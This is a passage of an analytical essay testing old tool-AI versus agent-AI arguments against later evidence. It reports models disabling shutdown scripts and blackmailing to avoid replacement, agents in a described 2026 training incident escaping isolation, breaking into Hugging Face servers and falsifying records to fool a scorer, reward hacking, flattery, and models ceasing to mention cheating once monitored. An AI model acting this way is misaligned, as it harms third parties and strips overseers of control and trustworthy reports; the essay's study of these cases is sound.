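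The dispute is still open. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the role of rewards in this kind of transfer as "less understood". Most of these experiments also used models small enough for a university to train, so leading laboratories may get more from the method. So far the evidence suggests that Yue and colleagues were right about standard training at this scale but too pessimistic about what rewards can do with a better set-up. Training with rewards can add skills, but the model needs something from pretraining or a teacher to build on.

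### With tools and without

Programming provided an early comparison of the same model with and without the ability to act. In October 2023, a Princeton-led group released SWE-bench, which gave systems 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects and checked their fixes with hidden tests. In the original set-up, a search program picked out relevant files and the model wrote a fix in one go. Claude 2 had the best result at the time, solving 1.96% of the problems.

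In spring 2024 SWE-agent, also from Princeton, let models open files, edit them and run code in a loop. With GPT-4 Turbo it solved about 12.5% of the problems, while the same model with retrieval alone solved about 1.3%. The model did much better when it could see the result of each step before choosing the next.

Much of this gain did not require an agent. In July 2024 a team at the University of Illinois released Agentless, a program with three fixed stages, so the model never decides what to do next. The model first narrows down where the fault is, then writes several candidate fixes, and the program runs tests and picks one. Agentless solved 27% of a 300-problem version of the benchmark, more than any open-source agent had, for about 34 cents a problem. In December its makers ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a 500-problem version, and it solved 50.8%. Anthropic's own agent scaffold had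 solved 49% with the same model.

The superset proof does not account for this failure. An agent could have chosen to follow Agentless's three stages, but the models of 2024 had not learned when to follow a routine, so choosing their own steps gave them more ways to go wrong. Agents overtook Agentless later, as developers trained models on longer tasks. Agentless still relied on running tests, so it is stronger evidence against letting the model choose its steps than against learning from results.

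A 2026 comparison comes closer to pure inference. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results on the test, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could also search the web and run code. The testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had evidently found it on such a site.

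The ability to act cut the model's errors by about 18%, from 43.2% of questions to 35.3%. That supports Gwern but hardly suggests that tool AIs are "much worse". The figure may also overstate the benefit of acting, because the version with tools could work through up to 3 million tokens (fragments of text) per question, and some of the gain presumably came from finding facts rather than from better reasoning.

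Knowledge also mattered more than skill at acting in a comparison between companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's flagship model of the same name scored 57.2% on the exam with tools. Claude Mythos Preview scored about the same without tools, though the two companies ran their tests differently.

### Games without instructions

A system that only answers questions would score nothing on ARC-AGI-3. Each environment in the benchmark is a small turn-based game with no stated rules or goal. The player has to try actions, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. People can solve every environment, and the organisers tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions a typical person needs. A system's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it uses.

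ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for Astra of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own memory features. With the standard scaffold, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Astra had the same freedom to act in both, so the 37-point difference measures the value of memory. In games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the OpenAI memory features.

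Another result on the standard scaffold is hard to reconcile with the superset proof. Astra scored 35.2% when set to do no extra reasoning, 17.5% when set to do a little, and 62.7% at the highest setting. By Gwern's logic, the option to reason before moving should never hurt, because the system can always decline to use it. But a little reasoning apparently did hurt, perhaps because it led to worse notes, and reasoning helped only when the model did a lot of it.

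With the better memory, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, are deterministic and have fixed goals.

A high score in these games shows that a model can learn by acting, which is part of intelligence as most people use the word, but not that acting made the model better at anything else. On ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles in which a system sees a few examples and infers the rule, OpenAI lists Astra at 98.5% and both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at 97.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, it lists them at 99.9%, 7.8% and 30.2% respectively. Differences between scaffolds probably exaggerate the gap, but three models that were almost equally good at inferring rules from given examples scored very differently when they had to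 find the examples themselves. Gwern's argument about choosing one's own data is most convincing here. It does not require removing human approval, because a person could press the buttons a tool recommended and report what happened.

### Predictors that never act

Some of the most successful AI in science makes no choices of this kind. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of building blocks in a protein and predicts the shape it folds into. It learned mostly from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined. In 2020 it won the field's main blind test by a wide margin, and for many proteins its accuracy was close to that of experiments. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2012, Yudkowsky had used protein structure prediction as an example of a problem whose answer no human could check by hand, though a laboratory can check it.

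Weather forecasting is similar. GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather data to predict conditions six hours ahead, and it forecasts up to ten days ahead by feeding each prediction back in. It beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its makers tested. The European centre that produces that physics-based forecast began running its own machine-learned model operationally in 2025.

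These fields suit passive learners. The atmosphere does not react to a forecast, and decades of careful measurement already exist. People collected the data by launching satellites and growing protein crystals, and a tool could learn from it afterwards. Where nobody has collected the data, a system that can choose the next experiment should have the advantage that Gwern described. But he wrote that agents would beat "any purely supervised learning", and nobody has shown that the ability to act would improve predictions in these two fields.

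Gwern's claim about intelligence therefore partly held up. Training models with rewards has produced better reasoners than training them only to predict, even on questions that require no action. But most of the models' breadth came from passive learning, which he had expected to stall. He also said tool AIs would be "possibly much worse" than agents, and this has been true mainly on tasks that require acting to get the information.

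## Did powerful predictors stay free of goals of their own?

AlphaFold and GraphCast only predict, and nobody suspects either of having goals. The leading language models are harder to judge because they start as predictors and then go through more training. Whether these models remained pure predictors is a separate question from whether the agents that developers build from them have goals of their own. The evidence on each is quite different, though people often treat them as one question.

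### From base model to product

A language model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues the text it is given. Someone who types "How do I get a coffee stain out of a shirt?" may get an answer, but may also get four more laundry questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To turn the model into a product, developers train it further on examples of helpful conversations, on people's ratings of its answers, and increasingly on tasks where success is rewarded. They then add standing instructions about how to behave, and often a scaffold.

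The two main kinds of training adjust the model in different ways:

```
pretraining:  raise log P(next word in the text | the words before it)
rewards:      raise log P(answer), in proportion to (its reward - the average reward)
```

In pretraining, the next word is already in the training text, so the model's predictions can't change it. When a model is trained with rewards, the results of its answer determine whether it becomes more likely to answer that way again. It can therefore learn to do whatever earns approval or passes the test, including things its developers never meant to reward.

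By this standard, the leading systems were no longer pure predictors by the time most people heard of them. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human ratings before launching it, and developers have relied much more on training with rewards since then. Some companies publish their base models, but hardly anyone uses one as an adviser.

Pretraining may not leave a model entirely neutral either. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a model trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for pleasing people makes the problem worse. They call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. (Yoshua Bengio, who led the work, is one of the pioneers of deep learning.)

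One commenter on Soares's 2023 post, who wanted to define tools by their lack of unconditional preferences ("goal agnosticism"), was more optimistic about base models. A base model's preferences are conditional. It continues a detective story when given the opening of one, and a chess game when given half of one, but it has no preference about which it gets. A prompt can make it pursue a goal for as long as the prompt lasts, but the underlying model stays neutral. The commenter thought that training on human feedback moved a model only slightly away from this neutrality, and that training an agent on rewards that arrive after many steps moved it much further.

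If that is right, we can infer little about an agent from the neutrality of the predictor it is built on. It also means that since 2023 developers have done more of the kind of training the commenter thought would remove that neutrality.

### Does planning require wanting?

Karnofsky thought it was a category error to ask what a tool wants, however capable the tool. His opponents argued that a strong enough search for plans should keep finding ones that involve gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, whatever the aim. Nearly any ambitious aim is easier to achieve with more money, information and computing power, and a plan usually fails if someone shuts down the system carrying it out. Bostrom called this tendency instrumental convergence, and Gwern came to share the worry after GPT-3. Yudkowsky went further and held that even answering questions requires goals.

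Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) replies with an argument about selection. Evolution kept only the organisms that survived long enough to reproduce, so every animal ability developed to serve survival. Training keeps the changes that improve a model's performance on tasks, and it doesn't reward a model for continuing to exist. Drexler compares AI systems to dogs and dairy cattle, which people bred to be useful and which would do badly in the wild. By default he expects "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He also points out that Bostrom's argument applies only to systems that act on final goals, though many people who repeat it apply it to any intelligent system.

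In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly says that "goal" can mean either the fixed drives of an evolved creature or a narrow target that someone has set for a program. He thinks existing systems have only such targets, and that a chatbot nobody questions will sit idle indefinitely.

Drexler concedes that models learn survival-minded behaviour from human writing and can reproduce it when the context prompts them to. In a footnote he lists other sources of goal-directed behaviour, including reinforcement learning in an environment and economic pressure. He calls these risks "contingent" because they come from design choices that people can change. But developers have been making those choices, so systems with drives could still become common even if Drexler is right that intelligence doesn't require them.

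In the discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares conceded in turn that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or scaffold tries to give them some. He denied that this contradicted his predictions. The two sides could therefore agree about GPT-4 and still expect different things from systems that finish much longer tasks.

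### The cauldron

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares used the scene in 2017 to explain why a simple goal can be dangerous. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. After a few buckets, it might calculate a 99% chance that the cauldron is full, which one more bucket could raise to 99.5% and the next to 99.7%. A wet floor doesn't lower the score, so the broom keeps fetching water. Switching it off would lower its expected score, so it also has a reason to prevent that.

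By 2023, people who remembered this example were asking why chatbots didn't behave like the broom. One commenter imagined "RobotGPT", a robot run by a language model, and thought it would undoubtedly soon be able to fill a cauldron without flooding the room, and stop if asked. Another pointed out that Google's PaLM-SayCan, a robot that follows requests in ordinary language, was already an early example. GPT-4 mostly didn't fail by taking instructions too literally, as it should have if the story described generally intelligent systems well. Someone else explained that a person who says "fill the cauldron" wants a full cauldron, not the greatest possible certainty of one, and that a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing can tell the difference.

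People who feared over-literal machines were wrong about how language models would understand requests. But Soares's argument also covered systems that keep trying to raise their chance of success, which a system can do even when it understands its instructions. When Claude filled Bun with empty stand-in functions to get the program to compile, it is hard to believe that it had misunderstood what Sumner wanted.

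### Would a model resist being switched off?

*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Each model worked through simple maths problems and, partway through, received a notice that its computer would be shut down. Several models changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could finish, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs.

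*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models still interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to. The rates varied a lot with the wording of the instruction. Oddly, models obeyed less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* repeated one condition 100 times with o4-mini and found resistance in about 15% of runs, compared with Palisade's 23.4%. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

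*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by a team at Google DeepMind, gives a less alarming explanation. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's set-up and concluded that the model was treating the maths problems as its main job. When the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. The same clarification worked on o3 and o4-mini.

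Critics replied that the original instruction had not been very ambiguous. A student who is told to take a maths quiz, and to let go of the pen if someone comes to take it, does not usually hide the pen. In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, in which a system avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the assigned task, from general instrumental convergence, a standing tendency to protect itself whatever the task. Palisade's results are good evidence of the narrow kind. The DeepMind result suggests these models had little of the general kind, since one clear sentence is unlikely to remove a strong drive to survive.

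Anthropic's best-known test, from 2025, put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and knew of no such case in real use, according to its summary, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. The scenario gave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where its reasoning treated the situation as real, but in only about 7% where it treated the situation as a test, so tests that look artificial may understate the behaviour.

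Later experiments tested how much the prompts were responsible. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), another Google DeepMind study found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the model's goal. Companies almost never use such language in their prompts. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, including Dawn Song, left it out and gave models the chance to save another AI model from being shut down. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if it had previously had good dealings with the other model.

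The prompts therefore explain much of this behaviour but not all of it, since nobody asked Gemini 3 Flash to be loyal. Drexler's point about mimicry is a plausible alternative explanation, because human writing is full of characters who rescue their friends. Such a learned pattern would still be dangerous in a system that could act on it, although it might be easier to train away than a basic drive.

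Reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended, is better documented and has been seen without invented scenarios. In OpenAI's standard example, an old one, a program trained on a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. In 2025, METR found that o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on METR's ordinary task suite. The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which probably explains most of the difference.

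### What happened at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models it did not plan to release. One was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and unusually persistent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were meant to be isolated from each other. Later that month an agent found a way to reach the internet, and in late June agents gained administrator access to the shared service.

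An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the information did not reach the people who responded when the service broke down on 4 July. Their repair happened to erase the agents' messages, and cybersecurity testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

The next test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, or "flag". There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these were impossible because the weakness could not be used to retrieve the flag. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

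On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a new message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. The agents soon found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting the flags, but they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check this. For the next few days, agents tried to learn how the scorer worked, to swap the target software for easier versions, and to falsify the records of their actions. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, gave the others hundreds of assignments.

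Agents targeted Hugging Face to look for clues in data stored there. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents broke into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other work to join the attack. They ran commands on dozens of servers, copied some private data and spread through much of the company's infrastructure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimated in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Nearly all the rest came from the persistent research model.

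Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

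### What were the agents after?

The first explanation was that the agents had been looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's analysis thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI likewise said its models had acted only to solve the evaluation.

METR gave a more specific account in August. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). An AI model sorted the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most appeared to have more than one.

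| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the scorer seemed to be the main reason, and for about 30% it was solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these classifications closely and could not question the research model. A written chain of thought may also leave out part of what drives a model's behaviour.

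The agents understood their instructions. METR found frequent reasoning that the attack was out of scope, such as "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were joining in. A few agents refused, and others limited what they did. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would mean deceiving a person. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. But it also found very little reasoning about hiding from people. When agents planned to falsify their records, they said the aim was to fool the automated scorer.

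This looks a lot like Soares's broom, which keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full. The agents already had the flag but kept working in case the scorer required something more. Unlike the broom, they had a fairly good idea that nobody wanted the extra work.

The agents showed little sign of self-preservation. Many volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, so that others could learn something about the scorer. "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective," one reasoned. This behaviour fits Drexler's view that training gives a system no reason to value its own survival. It fits less well with his idea of responsive agency, because no user had given the agents the role of helping a collective. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four causes of the incident, alongside reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks and unauthorised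 communication.

Whether the agents had goals of their own depends on how far they would have behaved the same way in other settings. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions, which suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on context. But a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded attempts to probe the surrounding systems, and these became more common during the run. The same kind of behaviour then appeared in a different setting, on tasks whose makers wanted something else. Soares had predicted that a capable system might pursue a different target from the one its developers intended, and a tendency to satisfy the grader by any available route is a fair example. METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a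 wider pattern.

The answer also depends on which of the three meanings of "agent" is used. The systems at Hugging Face were agents in Karnofsky's sense, since nobody approved their steps, and in the training sense, since OpenAI had trained them with rewards. Neither fact shows that they had lasting goals. Someone who defines an agent by lasting goals could read the same transcripts and conclude that the systems were tools that went far beyond their task. The same doubt applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI later shelved for acting outside its permitted scope.

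The claim that powerful thinking or search brings goals or dangerous plans with it therefore partly held up. Bostrom's warning about dangerous plans did well. As models improved and spent more effort on hard tasks, their searches turned up harmful plans that nobody had requested, although this happened in agents and he had warned about it in tools. Yudkowsky's claim that thinking itself needs goals did worse, because base models can pass professional exams without any stable aim that researchers have been able to identify. He could reply that those models were not powerful enough for the claim to apply.

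### A predictor by design

Because the leading developers stopped building pure predictors, the best test of Karnofsky's claim may have to come from someone who builds one on purpose. In early 2025 Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI", meant to understand the world without having goals of its own, and he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

The core of the design is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. In the Predictor's training data, most human writing counts as evidence about what people said. If someone online writes that a vaccine is dangerous, the data records that this person made the claim at a certain time and place, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is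 true. A model trained this way should learn to explain human drives without copying them.

Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answer. LawZero explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the World Cup. He can make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A reward for accuracy would therefore give him a motive to influence the result. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, which its answers cannot change.

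This deals with part of the problem in Yudkowsky's 2012 example of the patient who despairs and dies. A disinterested Predictor would not choose its forecast for the effect on the patient, but an honest forecast could still drive someone to suicide. LawZero therefore adds a guardrail, in which the Predictor estimates the chance of harm if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't:

```
excess risk = log-odds(harm if released) - log-odds(harm if withheld)
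release the answer only if excess risk is at most α
```

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If we assume the chance of harm would otherwise be 2%, the odds of harm rise 21-fold, from about 0.02 to 0.43. The excess risk is the natural logarithm of 21, about 3.0. With a limit of 1, the system withholds the answer because the excess risk is too high.

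Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor could cause a large disaster only by understating the risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose it had to understate the risk on 20 questions, and random error had a one in ten chance of causing this on each. If the errors were independent, the Predictor would understate the risk on all 20 about once in 10²⁰ tries. Independence is a simplification made for this example, but the real argument has a similar weakness, because it assumes that nothing in training pushes the errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues also measure safety against what a perfect reasoner would infer from the data, so the guardrail can miss a hazard that the data gives no hint of.

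The work is still far from producing a competitor to ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting human writing must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes the experiments that would test the assumptions. In *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a sympathetic critic doubts that the method would work in practice or in theory, and argues that a successful version would run into the same alignment failures as agents.

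Some of those failures could come from what other people do with the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not prevent anyone from making it part of an agent. Karnofsky made the same concession to Tallinn in 2011. LawZero is itself researching agents built on the Predictor. It wants to put the agency in separate code that people can inspect, with the guardrail controlling which actions go ahead.

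Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no wants, however capable it is, remains unsettled. Narrow predictors like AlphaFold fit it, and so do base models, though the characters they imitate can have wants. But the systems that now come closest to general intelligence have all had training that rewards them for results. Testing the claim would require a predictor about as capable as these systems but trained without such rewards.

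## Did AI advisers prove transparent and honest?

Rewards also shape what a system tells people when it can only answer questions. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky wrote that a tool would present its results "in a transparent and user-friendly manner", would show its reasoning, and would have no reason to trick anyone. By 2016 he doubted that such openness was generally achievable. Chatbots are a fair test of his original claim, because a chatbot that only returns text is a tool by his definition, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

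### The reporting step

In Karnofsky's design, the hard work is finished before the tool reports its answer. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky listed four parts of the design that nobody had said how to build, including the part that explains the answer to the user.

Deep Blue, his chess example, examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone reading one position a second would need more than six years to review one second of its search. Any explanation short enough to read omits nearly all of the reason for a move, and the system has to select what to include.

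In his DNA example, a laboratory could check the shape of the protein that supposedly cures cancer, but it would take a clinical trial to find out whether it works. The first patients would therefore be relying largely on the oracle's answer.

The obvious remedy is to reward the system for leaving its user well informed. In Yudkowsky's description, the system models the user and the world, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match the world after each possible explanation, and uses those predictions to choose one. A commenter, Viliam Bur, gave the example of a patient who despairs on hearing that death is certain and whose suicide ends the disease at no cost.

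Changing what the system is rewarded for only changes how it goes wrong:

```
accuracy:  pick the report r with the highest  P(forecast comes true | user reads r)
outcome:   pick the report r with the highest  value(what happens | user reads r)
approval:  pick the report r with the highest  rating(by the user | user reads r)
```

The first rule can favour Bur's answer, because making the forecast helps it come true. The second favours a falsehood whenever believing it would lead the user to do what the system counts as good. The third favours whatever the user enjoys hearing. Yudkowsky's example was a system rewarded for human happiness, which would have a reason to persuade people to take drugs. Under all three rules, the system can raise its score by changing the user.

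Advice can alter its own results without any such score. Gwern pointed out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example, changes the traffic it describes. If it sends enough drivers down a quiet street, that street becomes busy. Gwern also cited the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's worry that a tool's summary might omit the one drawback that matters to people or present a suggestion in the most attractive light.

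Karnofsky's answer was that the reporting step doesn't maximise anything. A programmer writes an instruction to summarise the calculation, and the program follows it. That is reasonable for Google Maps, because people designed its display by hand. But ChatGPT's way of wording answers came from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote, and some of that training rewarded the model for replies that people rated highly, which is close to the third rule.

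### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days users were posting conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and praised someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI attributed the problem to the training rewards. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose people ask about weak business plans, and 50% of them give an honest reply a thumbs-up while 70% give a flattering one a thumbs-up. If the model gives each reply half the time, the average is 60%. Training makes replies that score above average more common, so the model flatters more often with each round, even if it has no intention to deceive.

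The new version of the model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small live trial had liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and released it anyway. OpenAI was relying on ratings from the same users the model was misleading.

Later measurements suggest the update was an extreme case of a common tendency to flatter users. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested 11 leading models later in 2025. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The researchers also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who received flattering replies became surer they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated those replies as better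 and trusted the model more.

Another study, SycEval, tested three chatbots by disputing their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots shifted towards the user's position in 58.2% of cases. This usually led them to the right answer, but in 14.7% of all cases it led them to a wrong one.

Developers can reduce flattery when they measure it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave flattering replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5%. Many users then complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Nobody has caught a chatbot planning anything like Bur's answer to make a forecast come true. The evidence does show that chatbots consistently tend to tell users what they like to hear, partly because users encourage it.

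### What happens when the aim is to persuade

Flattery arose by accident, but in persuasion experiments researchers tell models to change someone's mind and measure how far they succeed. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Karnofsky's description of tool AI allows for persuasion, since the user considers what the tool displays and then decides what to do.

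*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports the strongest test of this ability, four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included laypeople, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand and practise live for hours, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), they moved people's views about 5 points further than the debaters and canvassers did. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

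Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage to how much information it could supply quickly. When they limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This is reassuring only if the information is true and the listener has time to check it.

Two large studies published in December 2025 cast doubt on whether AI advisers were transparent and honest. In one, researchers tested 19 models on nearly 80,000 people. A Bloomberg column, carried in Bulgarian as Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, reports that when told to persuade with facts and information, models such as GPT-4o made about 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation. With that instruction, the share of accurate claims from OpenAI's model fell from 78% to 62%, which means nine or ten of every 25 were wrong.

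In the other study, chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that they moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. Bots told not to use facts were much less persuasive. Most of the claims researchers checked were accurate, but bots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false ones, probably because they repeated patterns in their training data. Across the two studies, about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain, and a third in the United States.

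The researchers told these systems to persuade, so the results don't show that an ordinary adviser manipulates people without being told to. Hackenburg's canvassers also had to persuade in writing, without the face or voice they normally use. Tadepalli argues there is no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside the laboratory, though every campaign and intelligence agency could try it. One obstacle is that voters, unlike research subjects, aren't paid to keep talking to a bot.

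Still, the studies weaken the safeguard Karnofsky was counting on. His tool is safe largely because a person makes the decisions, and that person is a poorer check if the adviser is better at changing minds than any human expert. Yudkowsky admitted in 2012 that he had not made much progress on stating precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and nobody has measured that gain for persuasive advisers.

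### Does the written reasoning show the real reasons?

The other half of the promise was that users could see the tool's reasoning. For a while this looked hopeless, because a language model consists of billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't explain its answers. Then developers trained models to write out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering, which looks very much like what Karnofsky had asked for.

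A model can describe its own reasoning incorrectly because it can learn to do a task separately from learning to explain it. In March 2025 Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one, which is how people explain addition in the kind of text Claude was trained on.

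Anthropic then tested written reasoning directly. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If the hint changed the answer, an honest account should mention it:

```
faithfulness = answers that changed and mention the hint / answers that changed
```

After a correction for answers that would have changed by chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 scored 39%. In a further experiment, Anthropic trained models in six settings where a flawed scoring rule rewarded wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw more than 99% of the time, and in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

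These tests make the reasoning look worse than it is on hard problems, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR found in August 2025 that when a hint took work to use, the work nearly always appeared in the text. Similarly, OpenAI had reported that March that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of the model's cheating on programming tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%.

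But OpenAI then penalised the model for writing down an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it. This is about as close as an experiment has come to Yudkowsky's objection, because the developers rewarded the model for explanations that looked good, whether or not they were honest. It is also why several laboratories have agreed, at least in principle, to be careful about training on a model's reasoning.

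Users see even less of a model's reasoning than researchers do. Since o1, OpenAI has shown users a summary of the reasoning and hidden the original, partly to stop rivals from copying it. In September 2026, the company said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. This is probably true, since a developer has little to gain from admitting it about its own flagship model.

Karnofsky's claim that tools would report transparently and honestly failed, because the AI advisers people built often leave out their real reasons and lean towards what users want to hear. He could fairly say that none of these chatbots is the tool he described, whose reporting step would follow written instructions and earn no reward. A system like Bengio's Predictor may one day behave as he hoped. But he presented tools as what people would build by default, so the claim has to be judged against the advisers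 they did build.

### 722 manuscripts

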